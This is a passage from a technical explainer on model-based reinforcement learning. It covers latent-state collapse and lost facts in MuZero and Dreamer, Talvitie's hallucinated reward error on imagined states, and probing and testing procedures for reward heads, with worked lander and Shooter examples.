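Suppose the designer freezes the latent state and trains a new head to predict a reward of 1 when B is on. If the four states are equally likely, B is on in half the cases that map to each latent state. A head that predicts $p$ has a mean squared error of $\tfrac12(1-p)^2+\tfrac12p^2$, which has a minimum of 0.25 at $p=0.5$. More data or a larger head can't reduce the error below 0.25, but it could fall to zero if the latent state recorded both lamps.

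A correlation between the lamps can hide the fact that the latent state has dropped B. If B is on 90% of the time when A is on and 10% of the time when A is off, the head learns to predict 0.9 and 0.1, and its error falls to 0.09. But the latent state still contains nothing about B beyond what A implies, so if the correlation reverses after training, the error rises to 0.73.

Bisimulation preserves facts that affect reward only later. If the switch for A worked only while B was on, the result of toggling A when it was off would depend on B, so the latent state would have to record B as well.

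The reward and transition losses allow the encoder to drop B but don't force it to. Spare capacity or a reconstruction loss may preserve B. The theory therefore shows which facts the encoder might drop, but only testing the trained model can show whether it did.

### Collapse before the first reward

If A starts off and the agent hasn't yet toggled it, every recorded reward is 0. A single latent state for the whole room then predicts all rewards and transitions perfectly.

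*Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that when the reward is always zero, giving every state the same representation is a solution for losses based on bisimulation. Some agents measure bisimulation only for the actions their current policy takes. For these, *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) shows that the collapsed solution exists whenever that policy earns the same reward everywhere, even if other actions would earn more. This collapse can sustain itself because a policy that reads a constant latent state can't adapt its actions to the situation, so it may reach a different reward only by luck.

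The latent state can collapse even when rewards are available. Gelada and colleagues found that it tends to collapse early in DeepMDP training and then has to escape as the reward loss counteracts the collapse. Escaping took a few thousand updates in DonutWorld. They report that it is often much harder in complex environments such as Atari, and they suggest adding other losses, such as reconstruction.

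*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces differences between real rewards with differences between rewards sampled from a learned predictor. It proves that states in the region without reward then stay apart on average. That rules out total collapse but doesn't guarantee that the distances reflect anything useful.

A more direct remedy is a training target that doesn't depend on reward. The world model in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), which compresses the output of a frozen vision network, collapses if it isn't also trained to reconstruct that output. DreamerV3 has such a target from the first frame because its decoder reconstructs observations. MuZero doesn't reconstruct observations, so before the first reward it has little to learn from except the visit counts of its own search.

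### When the model itself is random

A latent state can also misrepresent how random the environment is. MuZero's value loss compares the value predicted at an imagined latent state with a target from the real episode. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that losses of this type are uncalibrated when the model samples its next state, meaning the model with the lowest loss can be wrong even with unlimited data. The expected loss includes the variance of the predicted value across the model's samples, so training favours models with too little randomness.

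Suppose a gust leaves the lander in a good position, worth 100, with probability 0.7, and otherwise in a bad one, worth 0. The model samples the good position with probability $p$, independently of the actual outcome. The sampled and actual positions differ with probability $0.7-0.4p$, and each mismatch gives a squared error of $100^2 = 10{,}000$. The correct model, with $p=0.7$, therefore has an expected loss of 4,200. A model in which the gust never does any harm, with $p=1$, has an expected loss of only 3,000, even though it overestimates the average value by 30.

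Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's samples, which the agent can estimate by drawing at least two. In this example the variance is $10{,}000\,p(1-p)$, so the corrected loss has its minimum of 2,100 at $p=0.7$ and rises to 3,000 at $p=1$. The correction makes the average value right but not necessarily the value of each state, so they recommend training the value function with a standard loss.

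The bias comes from randomness in the model, whether or not the environment is random, and it is a risk for stochastic versions of MuZero. An earlier analysis, *λ-models* (2023), had attributed it to stochastic environments. Ordinary MuZero is deterministic and can predict a single latent state with a value of 70, which is correct on average. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model with the correct average value exists for one-step predictions under fairly general continuity conditions. Dreamer's dynamics predictor is random, but it learns from the KL loss instead of value errors, so the argument about bias doesn't apply to it.

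On small random problems with a known reward function, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. It also clearly improved a MuZero-style agent on simulated humanoid tasks, but made less difference on simulated dog tasks.

### What trained agents keep

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The latent state had four numbers. They encoded a grid of positions and speeds and plotted the results in three dimensions. The grid largely survived, though stretched in some places and compressed in others, and states with similar values lay close together. But position and speed both matter for reaching the goal, and four numbers are plenty for two facts, so the agent had little reason to drop anything.

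They also traced one successful episode through the latent space in two ways, first by encoding every real observation, and then by encoding only the first and using the dynamics function with the recorded actions to imagine the later states. In repeated experiments, the imagined states ended up in a completely different region from the encoded ones. Either adding a loss that pulls imagined states towards observed ones or training a decoder on the imagined states brought the two paths closer together and sped up learning on MountainCar. Neither helped on CartPole, where rewards are frequent.

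Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested what MuZero's latent state contains by training a decoder, behind a stop-gradient, to reconstruct the image from it. In the games Chaser and Climber, they compared this agent with one whose reconstruction loss shaped the latent state. In Chaser, the decoder could recover the character's precise position from plain MuZero's latent state only for the current frame. In the agent trained with reconstruction, it could still recover the position five imagined steps later. Plain MuZero's latent state had therefore lost information that matters for reward. The evidence consists of example frames from two games, without an error rate.

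The same researchers measured performance on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels per game for 30 million frames and then played new levels. Scores range from 0, the lowest possible in a game, to 1, the highest.

| Agent | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a value-equivalent model | 0.45 |
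| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with a self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

The contrastive loss trains the model to distinguish the frames that came next from unrelated frames, and the self-predictive loss trains it to predict its own future latent states. Adding these losses barely helped with 10 training levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more. Among agents that did equally well on the training levels, those with an added loss generally did better on new ones, so the benefit wasn't just faster learning. When trained with reward and value losses alone, the latent state apparently left out information that matters in unfamiliar levels, even though the rules for earning reward stayed largely the same.

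*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded latent states in two board games and three Atari games. The latent states were better in the board games, and they became less accurate the longer the model ran without new observations. The agents were trained with added reconstruction and consistency losses, so the results don't show what plain MuZero keeps.

### Transfer to new rewards

Anand and colleagues also tested new reward functions on Meta-World's robot arm. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks, then tested them on new tasks, both immediately and after 10 million more frames of training. The table gives success rates.

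| Test | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks, immediate | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 training tasks, after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 training tasks, immediate | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 45 training tasks, after fine-tuning | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made almost no difference to immediate performance. Success rates after fine-tuning were slightly higher with it, but Anand and colleagues found no benefit when they added up failures over all of fine-tuning.

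The researchers suggest that transfer may have been weak because the latent state over-represents features that matter for the training tasks. But they also point out that the recorded data favoured those tasks, and that the agent had to discover what each new task rewarded. The experiment can't separate these causes, so the weak transfer doesn't show that the latent state lacked the information needed for the new tasks.

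A Dreamer experiment has the same difficulty. Ying, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a simulated cheetah for running within a target range of speeds. They trained agents on four ranges and tested them on two new ones. Dreamer averaged 250 points on the training tasks and 3 on the new ones. Their own agent, Task Aware Dreamer, averaged 952 and 877.

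Nothing in Dreamer's input indicated which speed earned a reward, so its results don't show that its latent state had lost the cheetah's speed. The missing information also explains Dreamer's poor score on the training tasks. Ying and colleagues prove that a policy that reads only states and actions can do no better across several tasks than on a single task with their average reward. In the lamp example, if half the episodes reward A and half reward B, the best prediction when only one lamp is on is 0.5, even if the latent state records both lamps perfectly.

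Task Aware Dreamer, by Ying and colleagues, feeds past rewards into the recurrent state and adds a loss for identifying the current task. Even without that loss, past rewards helped Dreamer tell tasks apart. Ying and colleagues never blocked the reward gradient, so their results don't show what that gradient added to the latent state or removed from it.

### A test for lost facts

To find out whether the latent state lost a fact, the designer can train small networks, called probes, to predict that fact from the frozen latent state. For the lander, the distance to the pad affects the reward, while the position of a distant boulder might not. The test could go as follows:

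1. Train two models on the same recorded data, one with the ordinary reward gradient and one with it blocked (in DreamerV3, together with the critic's replay gradient). MuZero's value and policy targets depend on reward too, so a version with all three gradients blocked needs another training signal, such as reconstruction, and the ordinary version should get the same addition.
2. Record new episodes along with the simulator's true values, and place the boulder at random so that a probe can't infer its position from the lander's. Use separate episodes to train and test the probes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
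3. Freeze both models and train one linear probe for each fact. Give it the whole latent vector, because any single number in a Dreamer latent state may mix relevant and irrelevant features, as *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) notes.
4. Compare each probe's error with that of a control trained on shuffled targets, as *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) does. An error at 100% of the control's means that the probe found nothing useful. Then repeat the test with a small nonlinear probe, which can find information that a linear one misses.
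5. Relabel the recorded episodes with a new reward, such as 1 whenever the lander is within two metres of the boulder, and train only a new reward head on the frozen latent states. Compare its error with that of a constant prediction and that of a head that reads the simulator's true state. For the lamps, these reference errors are 0.25 and 0.

Relabelling avoids the problem in the Meta-World and cheetah experiments, because the new head receives the new reward directly and the agent doesn't have to discover it. The designer should train each model several times and compare the difference between the two versions with the spread between runs. The results for the boulder then have these likely explanations:

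| Ordinary model | Reward gradient blocked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fails | Probe succeeds | The reward gradient displaced the boulder |
| Probe fails | Probe fails | The other losses didn't preserve it either |
| Probe succeeds | Probe succeeds | The reward gradient did little harm |
| Probe succeeds | Probe fails | The reward gradient helped preserve it |

Ma and colleagues found that higher reward weights made the positions of task-relevant objects easier to recover from the latent state, so the last row would be unsurprising for facts that do affect the reward.

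Imagined latent states should have their own probes. A probe trained on observed states may fail on imagined ones simply because they lie in a different region of the latent space, as they do in MountainCar, where the observed and imagined paths diverge.

### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe shows that the latent state contains a fact, but the agent may not use it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four planning agents, unrelated to Dreamer and MuZero, on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Linear probes recovered the true state about equally well from all four, explaining 89% or 90% of its variance, but the agents' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. *LeWorldModel* (2026) similarly reports that on a navigation task, its agent matched or beat a rival on every probe but planned less well.

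Changing the latent state can test whether the model uses a fact. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, ran this test on IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models whose designs differ from Dreamer's and MuZero's, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Zhang then shifted the models' internal states along the probe directions, and the models' predictions changed accordingly. A designer could shift the lander's latent state along the boulder direction and check whether the predicted reward changes. Small shifts are more informative, because a large one may produce a vector that the encoder never would.

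A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the latent state may lack the fact or may encode it in a form that a small probe can't learn from the available data. Retraining the reward head has the same limitation, so the comparison with the blocked model matters more than either result alone.

A probe can have high average accuracy even when the latent state lacks a detail that affects the reward. If the lander's horizontal position varies evenly over 100 metres, a probe with a typical error of one metre explains 99.9% of the variance. But moving the lander one metre can put it on the gravel instead of the pad, which changes the reward from +100 to −100. The designer should therefore also train a probe to predict whether the legs are on the pad, and score it only on frames close to touchdown.

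## Why real data do not fix the reward of an imagined state

The reward head can predict wrong rewards in imagination even when the latent state records whether the legs are on the pad. During a rollout, the dynamics model may produce a latent state that the encoder would never output, such as one that codes partly for a landed craft and partly for a wreck. The replay buffer holds no reward for this state because no real observation corresponds to it. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) argued that more real data can't determine the right prediction for such a state, and that even a reward function with no errors on real states can ruin an agent's plans.

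### A bullseye drawn wrongly

Talvitie's example is a simple video game called Shooter. A spaceship moves left and right along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets near the top. Each shot costs 1 point. A hit earns 10 points, or 20 for a bullseye. The target then explodes, and the look of the explosion shows how much the hit was worth.

The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next frame from a patch of 7 by 5 pixels around it in the current frame. For some pixels of a target, the patch is too small to include the bullet just below. So when the bullet hits the bullseye, the model draws part of the explosion wrongly and produces a frame that could never appear in the real game.

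This malformed frame never appears in real data, so a hand-written reward function could assign it 0, 20 or a million points and still be correct on every real frame. The best value for planning is 20, because the same actions in the real game would have hit the bullseye. But that value depends on this model's particular flaw. If another model produced the same frame after a near miss, the best value would be 0.

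### Hallucinated reward error

To measure such mistakes, Talvitie runs the model and the environment in parallel, from the same real state and with the same actions. After some steps, the environment is in state $s$ and the model in state $z$, which may look quite different. The hallucinated reward error is the gap between the reward predicted at $z$ and the reward received at $s$. The main theorem is

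$$\mathbb E\big|Q_T-\hat Q_T\big|\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb E\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|.$$

$Q_T$ is the expected return over $T$ steps in the environment, and $\hat Q_T$ is the model's estimate of it. $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ is the predicted one. If the model generates the wrong frame but the reward head predicts the right reward, that step adds nothing to the bound.

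The proof subtracts one return from the other step by step. Since the actions match, each step leaves the difference between a real reward and a predicted one. By the triangle inequality, the absolute difference between the returns is at most the sum of the absolute differences at each step. The proof never uses a true reward for $z$.

For each possible action, Talvitie's planner averages the returns of many imagined rollouts, then picks the action with the highest average, so the value error can lead it to choose a worse action. Compared with any other policy, the planner loses at most $4/(1-\gamma)$ times the value error (40 times at $\gamma=0.9$), plus a term for its own limitations.

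The theorem requires the environment to be deterministic and the rollout policy to be blind, meaning that it chooses actions without regard to the state. A blind policy can, for example, choose actions uniformly at random or follow a fixed list.

A coin example in Talvitie's *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows what goes wrong otherwise. The environment flips a coin once and leaves it as it fell. If heads gives a reward of 1 at every later step and tails gives 0, a perfect model has a hallucinated reward error of 0.5 per step, because its own coin flip differs from the real one half the time. Its expected return is still exactly right. The inequality holds, but it no longer separates good models from bad ones. A policy that reacts to the state can cause the same mismatch in a deterministic environment, because it may choose different actions in the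 environment and the model.

### Why this beats adding two errors

A more common approach adds the reward error on real states to the error of the dynamics model:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb E\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(s_t,a_t)\big|\;+\;2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb E\big[1-\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here rewards lie between 0 and $M$, and $\hat P$ is the probability that the model gives to the true next state. Talvitie proves that the hallucinated reward error is at most this sum. If the model is in the same state as the environment, the two rewards differ only by the ordinary reward error. If the states differ, the rewards can differ by at most $M$, and the dynamics term already accounts for this worst case.

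Suppose the model generates a malformed explosion in the third frame of a rollout and then generates correct frames again. Suppose also that the head makes no errors on real frames, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $M$ is 20.

| Reward predicted for the malformed frame | Error in the return | Hallucinated reward error | Reward error plus dynamics error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 32.4 |
| 0 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 32.4 |

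The sum is the same for a head that makes the model useful and for one that hides the bullseye from the planner.

Since the theorem has no separate term for dynamics error, a model could in principle follow rules unrelated to the real game and still have no hallucinated reward error. The dynamics still matter indirectly, because if the model stays in a single state whatever the agent does, no reward head can predict rewards that change.

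### Training the head on the model's own frames

To reduce the hallucinated reward error, Talvitie extended an algorithm called Hallucinated DAgger-MC. The original version learned a dynamics model but took the reward function as given. The extended version repeats these steps:

1. Choose a starting state and action, partly by following the current plan and partly from an exploration distribution meant to cover the states that a good policy would visit.
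2. Run the environment and the model from there with the same randomly chosen actions.
3. At each step, train the reward head to predict the real reward from the model's state. A standard method would use the environment's state as the input.
4. Train the dynamics model to predict the real next state from its own current state, so that it learns to recover from its mistakes.
5. Make a new plan with the updated model and head.

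In Shooter, the third step adds the malformed frame to the training data with a reward of 20.

Even if no available dynamics model is accurate, the algorithm is guaranteed to produce a good policy in the limit if the exploration distribution suits a good policy, the planner's error is small, both learners eventually do as well as the best fixed choice in their class, and some available reward function has a low hallucinated error for the learned dynamics. The guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all iterations and assumes unlimited samples in each iteration. The algorithm may miss the best combination of dynamics model and reward head, because it doesn't train the dynamics model to make rewards easier to predict.

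Talvitie tested the algorithm on three versions of Shooter, with 500 training rollouts per iteration and 50 trials of each setup. The "perfect" reward function checked the three target positions for the exact explosions that the real game draws. The learned heads were linear functions of small pixel patterns and could also represent the true reward exactly. The table gives the results when the dynamics model trained on its own frames.

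| Version of Shooter | "Perfect" reward function | Head trained on real frames | Head trained on model frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can predict every pixel | Slightly worse than planning with a perfect model | Better than the "perfect" function | About as good as planning with a perfect model |
| The bullseyes move, and one frame doesn't show which way | Worst of the three | Better | Best |
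| The patch is too small to draw explosions correctly | Fails | Poor | About as good as planning with a perfect model |

In the last version, the dynamics model could produce stable rollouts but not a correct explosion. The "perfect" reward function detected no explosion, so it gave no reward for hits. The head trained on model frames learned what a hit looks like in those frames.

The head trained on real frames did better than the "perfect" function because the pixel patterns it had learned happened to generalise to some malformed frames. Talvitie calls that benefit coincidental, since nothing in standard training guides the head on such frames. When the dynamics model was trained only on real frames, it failed badly in the second and third versions. In the second, retraining the head on model frames still made the agent play better than random.

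Shooter is one small game, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere, but it does show that a reward function can make no errors on real states and still be useless for planning.

### A bound that keeps the errors apart

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, return to the approach of adding a reward error and a dynamics error, and they give each its own coefficient:

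$$\big|J-\hat J\big|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}+C\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma},\qquad C=\frac{\gamma k L_r}{1-\gamma k L_f},\qquad k=1+L_\pi.$$

$J$ is the policy's true return and $\hat J$ is its return in the model. $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the model's largest errors in reward and next state over all states and actions. $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, reward and policy, which limit how much each function's output can change when its input changes by one unit. The coefficient of $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the coefficient of $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is $C/(1-\gamma)$. The bound holds for deterministic dynamics, and only when $\gamma k L_f < 1$.

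With $\gamma=0.9$, $L_f=L_r=1$ and $L_\pi=0$, $C$ is $0.9/0.1=9$, and the coefficients are

$$\frac{1}{0.1}=10\quad\text{for reward error},\qquad \frac{9}{0.1}=90\quad\text{for dynamics error}.$$

A reward error of 0.1 therefore adds 1 to the bound, and a dynamics error of 0.1 adds 9. Dynamics errors add more because they accumulate. After $t$ steps the model's state can be off by $t$ times the one-step error, and the sum of $0.9^t\,t$ over all steps is 90.

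At the discount of 0.997 that DreamerV3 and MuZero use on Atari, the same constants give coefficients of 333 and about 111,000. If $L_f$ is 1, the bound stops applying once $L_\pi$ exceeds about 0.003, so it covers only policies that barely react to the state. A reward that jumps from −100 to +100 at the edge of a landing pad is another problem, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant as a function of position.

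Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 small control problems with deliberately perturbed models. It held every time, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual error in the return was about 65. The median ratio was 29 for problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, and 286 for the other synthetic problems. In a few cases the bound was nearly exact.

This bound covers policies that react to the state, which Talvitie's theorem doesn't, but it needs an assumption that fails in Shooter. If $\hat s$ is the model's state, the proof splits the reward gap at each step into two parts:

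$$r(s)-\hat r(\hat s)=\big[r(s)-r(\hat s)\big]+\big[r(\hat s)-\hat r(\hat s)\big].$$

Both brackets contain $r(\hat s)$, the true reward at a state that only the model has visited. The proof also uses the true next state from $\hat s$. A malformed frame has no true reward or true next state. A designer could invent a reward for such frames, and the bound would hold for it if it respected the Lipschitz constant. But $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ would then include the head's error against the invented values, and real data cannot measure that error.

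In another of their experiments, set in a synthetic environment, doubling the training data roughly halved the reward error but lowered the dynamics error by only 7%, both measured as mean squared error on held-out transitions. A low reward error can therefore be misleading, because the reward head can be very accurate on real states while the dynamics model still produces states that the head has never encountered.

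### When the encoder can adapt too

In Shooter, the frames have a fixed meaning, so the reward head has to adapt to whatever frames the dynamics model generates. The meaning of a latent state is learned, so the encoder can learn codes that are easy to predict, and the dynamics model can represent a landing in its own way, as long as the reward head predicts the right reward from it. In de Vries and colleagues' MountainCar experiment, MuZero's imagined latent states moved into a different region from the observed ones. By Talvitie's criterion, that separation isn't an error in itself, because only the predicted rewards have to match.

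Talvitie suggests training the dynamics and the reward head together to reduce the hallucinated reward error, and cites the Predictron and Value Prediction Networks as attempts to do so. But sparse rewards may make it much harder to learn reward sequences than state sequences.

In one robot model, the predicted reward was sometimes right when the imagined state was wrong. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) jointly trained a video generator and a reward head that reads the generator's latent states. They then ran recorded action sequences through the model and compared the outcomes with the real ones, using 50 samples for each of eight tasks. The generated video showed the correct outcome, success or failure, in 88.5% of cases, and the predicted reward was correct in 87.25%. On the cup-placing task, the reward was correct in 47 cases and the video in 45, so in at least two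 cases the reward was right although the video showed the wrong outcome.

Joint training helps only if some loss connects imagined latent states to real rewards. DreamerV3 has no such loss, because its reward head trains on latent states encoded from observations. The KL terms make imagined states resemble these, but some mismatch remains. If the encoder never outputs a latent state that is part landed craft and part wreck, the recorded rewards don't determine what the head predicts for it, just as they don't determine the reward for Shooter's malformed frame. Talvitie's head trained on real frames had the same problem and did well only if it happened to generalise. In Dreamer-type models, *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that predicted rewards were accurate with regular observations but systematically too high without them.

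### What MuZero's training already covers

MuZero's reward loss compares the rewards predicted along recorded actions with the real ones, as in Talvitie's theorem, but uses cross-entropy instead of absolute error. Unlike in Talvitie's algorithm, MuZero's reward errors train the dynamics function and the encoder as well as the head.

But MuZero reduces this error only for the actions in the replay buffer, and only for five steps. Talvitie's theorem averages over the actions of the planner's rollout policy, and the algorithm collects real rewards for those actions. MuZero's recorded actions instead come from searches that started from real observations. As Talvitie pointed out about an earlier Atari model, choosing actions based on the environment's state keeps the model's rollout aligned with the real one, but may leave the model untrained on the states and actions that a policy would reach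 when run in the model. In the lander example, MuZero may predict the right rewards for every recorded descent but the wrong reward for a burn that occurs only in search.

MuZero's search can also continue past the end of an episode, where the environment gives no rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose a training target for these nonexistent states by treating final states as absorbing, so that the network should keep predicting the same value however far the search continues. Illegal moves lead to nonexistent states too, but the search rules them out only at its first step. After that, it relies on the policy network learning to assign little probability to moves that never occur in the training games.

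### Adding the same training to Dreamer

A designer could also train DreamerV3's head on imagined latent states, but random outcomes would cause the problem from the coin example. Suppose again that a gust lets the lander touch down safely with probability 0.7. The model draws an outcome independently of the recorded one, so imagined landings and imagined wrecks are both paired with +100 in 70% of cases and −100 in the rest. A head trained only on these pairs would predict 40, the correct average, for both.

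MuZero's deterministic dynamics function avoids this mismatch because both outcomes share one imagined state. Voelcker and colleagues prove a similar result about value learning with stochastic models. The bias remains even if the real environment replaces the learned model, because the same state can lead to next states with different values.

In *Perception into Imagination*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in a DreamerV3 agent that has to find targets in mazes. The agent keeps a separate record of where it last saw each target. During imagination, it updates the current target's direction and distance after every predicted movement and passes both to the policy and the critic.

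Li and colleagues added a second reward loss to the usual one. From every fourth replayed step, the model imagined 15 steps using the recorded actions, and the reward head learned to predict the recorded rewards from the imagined states. A stop-gradient ensured that this loss updated only the head. In a further version, the head also received the target's direction and distance.

| Environment | Usual reward loss | Added loss on imagined states | Added loss, and the head receives the target's position |
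|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Maze, 9×9 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 25.2 |
| Memory Maze, 13×13 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 30.4 |
| MiniWorld, 9×9 | 18.1 | 20.8 | 21.8 |

The numbers are average returns. The added loss alone clearly helped in MiniWorld, made no clear difference in the small Memory Maze, and lowered the return in all six paired runs of the large one. Li and colleagues don't identify the cause of that drop. It may occur because the target sometimes changes during the 15 steps, and the model can't determine the new target without a new observation.

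Giving the head the target's position raised the return substantially in both Memory Mazes, but the further gain in MiniWorld was too small to be certain. This fits Talvitie's point that some dynamics models leave an error that no head can remove. If the imagined latent state doesn't show how far away the target is, retraining the head can't make it predict when the agent will arrive. But Li and colleagues didn't test the position input without the added loss, so the gain may not depend on training with imagined states.

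## Measuring the reward head on imagined states

A designer can measure a reward head's error on imagined states by running the imagined actions in the real environment or a simulator and comparing the predicted rewards with the actual ones. The result depends on which actions are tested. In a flight task, for example, the head may predict rewards well on recorded flights but poorly on those the current policy produces. If crashes are rare, the average error over all steps can also be low even when the head gets the reward wrong at every crash.

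### The procedure

For the lander, a full test has five parts. Each uses episodes that the agent didn't train on.

1. Encode each recorded frame and compare the head's prediction from the observed latent state with the recorded reward.
2. Start from an observed latent state and run the dynamics model with the recorded actions but no new frames. Compare predicted and recorded rewards at every depth the agent uses, which is 15 steps in DreamerV3.
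3. Save the simulator's state and let the current policy act in imagination from the matching latent state. Then restore the simulator and run the same actions there.
4. From the same saved states, run action sequences that the policy would seldom choose, and sort the errors by how likely each sequence was.
5. Pick out touchdowns, crashes and other rare steps that matter, and predict each one from 1, 5 and 15 steps before. Count imagined crashes and landings that never happened as well as real ones that the model missed.

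The test with recorded actions needs no simulator, so it suits real robots. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) applied it to a robot pushing a block, with a reward function that was itself learned. As a share of the reward's spread within an episode, the prediction error rose from 7% at one step ahead to 43% at seven steps, the planner's horizon.

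The same experiment had two controls. One repeated the last reward, and early in training it predicted better than the model beyond the first step. The other replaced the robot's action with a different one that the planner might have chosen in the same state. This raised the one-step error by about 9%, so the prediction depended only modestly on the action. A model that ignores actions can't help the planner choose between them, even if it scores well on recorded data.

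The designer should keep the sign of each error to help distinguish zero-mean noise from systematic bias. Timor and colleagues prove that independent, zero-mean reward noise leaves the Reinforce gradient, which DreamerV3 uses to train its actor, correct on average. More rollouts reduce the extra variance. A systematic bias that changes with the policy's behaviour distorts the gradient however many rollouts the agent averages.

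A bias that is the same for every option does little harm. If the head overrates every descent by 20 points, the best descent still ranks first, but overrating only the fastest one by 5 may change which descent the agent chooses. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, tested how much this distinction matters by predicting the outcomes of 300 action sequences from the same starting state. They split the error in the predicted latent states into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them.

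The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, including two of DreamerV3's four tasks, correcting only the smaller part led to better action choices than correcting only the common part. The planners in these tests minimised the distance to a goal and used no reward head, but the same check works for predicted returns. The designer ranks several action sequences from the same state, once by predicted return and once by real return, and compares the rankings.

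### Finding the network at fault

Suppose the real lander crashes for −100, but the head predicts −10 at that step of a rollout with the same actions. Let $z$ be the observed latent state at the crash and $\hat z$ the imagined one. The error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\hat r(\hat z)-r=\big[\hat r(z)-r\big]+\big[\hat r(\hat z)-\hat r(z)\big].$$

If the head predicts −80 from the observed latent state, 20 of the total error of 90 comes from the first bracket, which is the head's error on the crash even with the real frame available. The other 70 comes from the second bracket, which is the error added by switching to an imagined latent state. The designer can measure every term in this split, whereas the split in Timor and colleagues' proof needed the true reward of an imagined state.

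*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses a similar split to show that the dynamics model's contribution to the return error can grow quadratically with rollout length, while the reward head's own error adds up only linearly.

A large second bracket doesn't yet prove that the dynamics model missed the crash. The imagined lander may still be flying, or it may have crashed in a form that the head misreads, like the malformed explosion in Talvitie's Shooter. To find out, the designer can freeze the agent and train a new reward head on imagined latent states, using the recorded actions and rewards. Its predictions on fresh episodes help to locate the fault:

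| Original head, observed state | Original head, imagined state | New head, imagined state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The imagined state contains the crash, but the head misreads it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The dynamics model didn't reach the crash |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The latent state contains the crash, but the head never learned to read it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The encoder lost the relevant fact, or the observations never showed it |

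The new head is less informative when the model samples random outcomes, because an imagined landing may then get the same label as a real crash. A decoded image or a probe for ground contact can show more directly whether the imagined craft reached the ground.

It also helps to look at neighbouring steps. In Pong, *Demystifying MuZero Planning* found regular spikes in MuZero's reward error because the predicted points were mistimed relative to the real ones. Adding up rewards over a short window distinguishes a late reward from a missing one.

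Min and colleagues compared planning on predicted outcomes with planning on the encoded real outcomes of the same actions. For DreamerV3, using the encoded real outcomes improved both the ranking of actions and the actions selected on three of the four tasks, so the latent states encoded from real observations contained ranking information that was lost in prediction. On the fourth task, moving a cube, even the encoded real outcomes ranked the actions poorly, so the problem was in the representation or in how the planner measured distance to the goal.

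Substituting real data can also show when in a rollout the errors occur. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) ran image-generating models of Atari games for 60 steps with recorded actions. They replaced the generated frames at selected steps with real ones and measured how much of the error in the return disappeared. A separate detector inferred rewards and episode endings from pairs of frames.

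| Steps replaced with real frames | Median share of return error removed |
|---|---|
| Around real rewards and episode endings | 70% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 17% |
| The same number, with the largest pixel errors | 15% |

The frames around rewards looked as accurate as the others, so image quality did not reveal the reward errors. The pattern held when the models' own reward heads replaced the detector. It also held for a model trained on Breakout with Dreamer's type of latent state, where replacing the event steps removed 44% of the error and replacing random steps removed 6%. Allowing predictions to be up to eight steps off recovered few of the events that the deterministic models had missed, so mistiming explained little of the pattern.

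Boxing was an exception for the DIAMOND model, whose imagined return averaged 6.67 against a true average of 2.31. Replacing imagined frames with real ones at the true reward events removed only 12% of the error, while replacing them everywhere else removed 72%. The model apparently predicted rewards where none occurred, an error that a test restricted to real events would have missed.

### Predicted rewards that are too high

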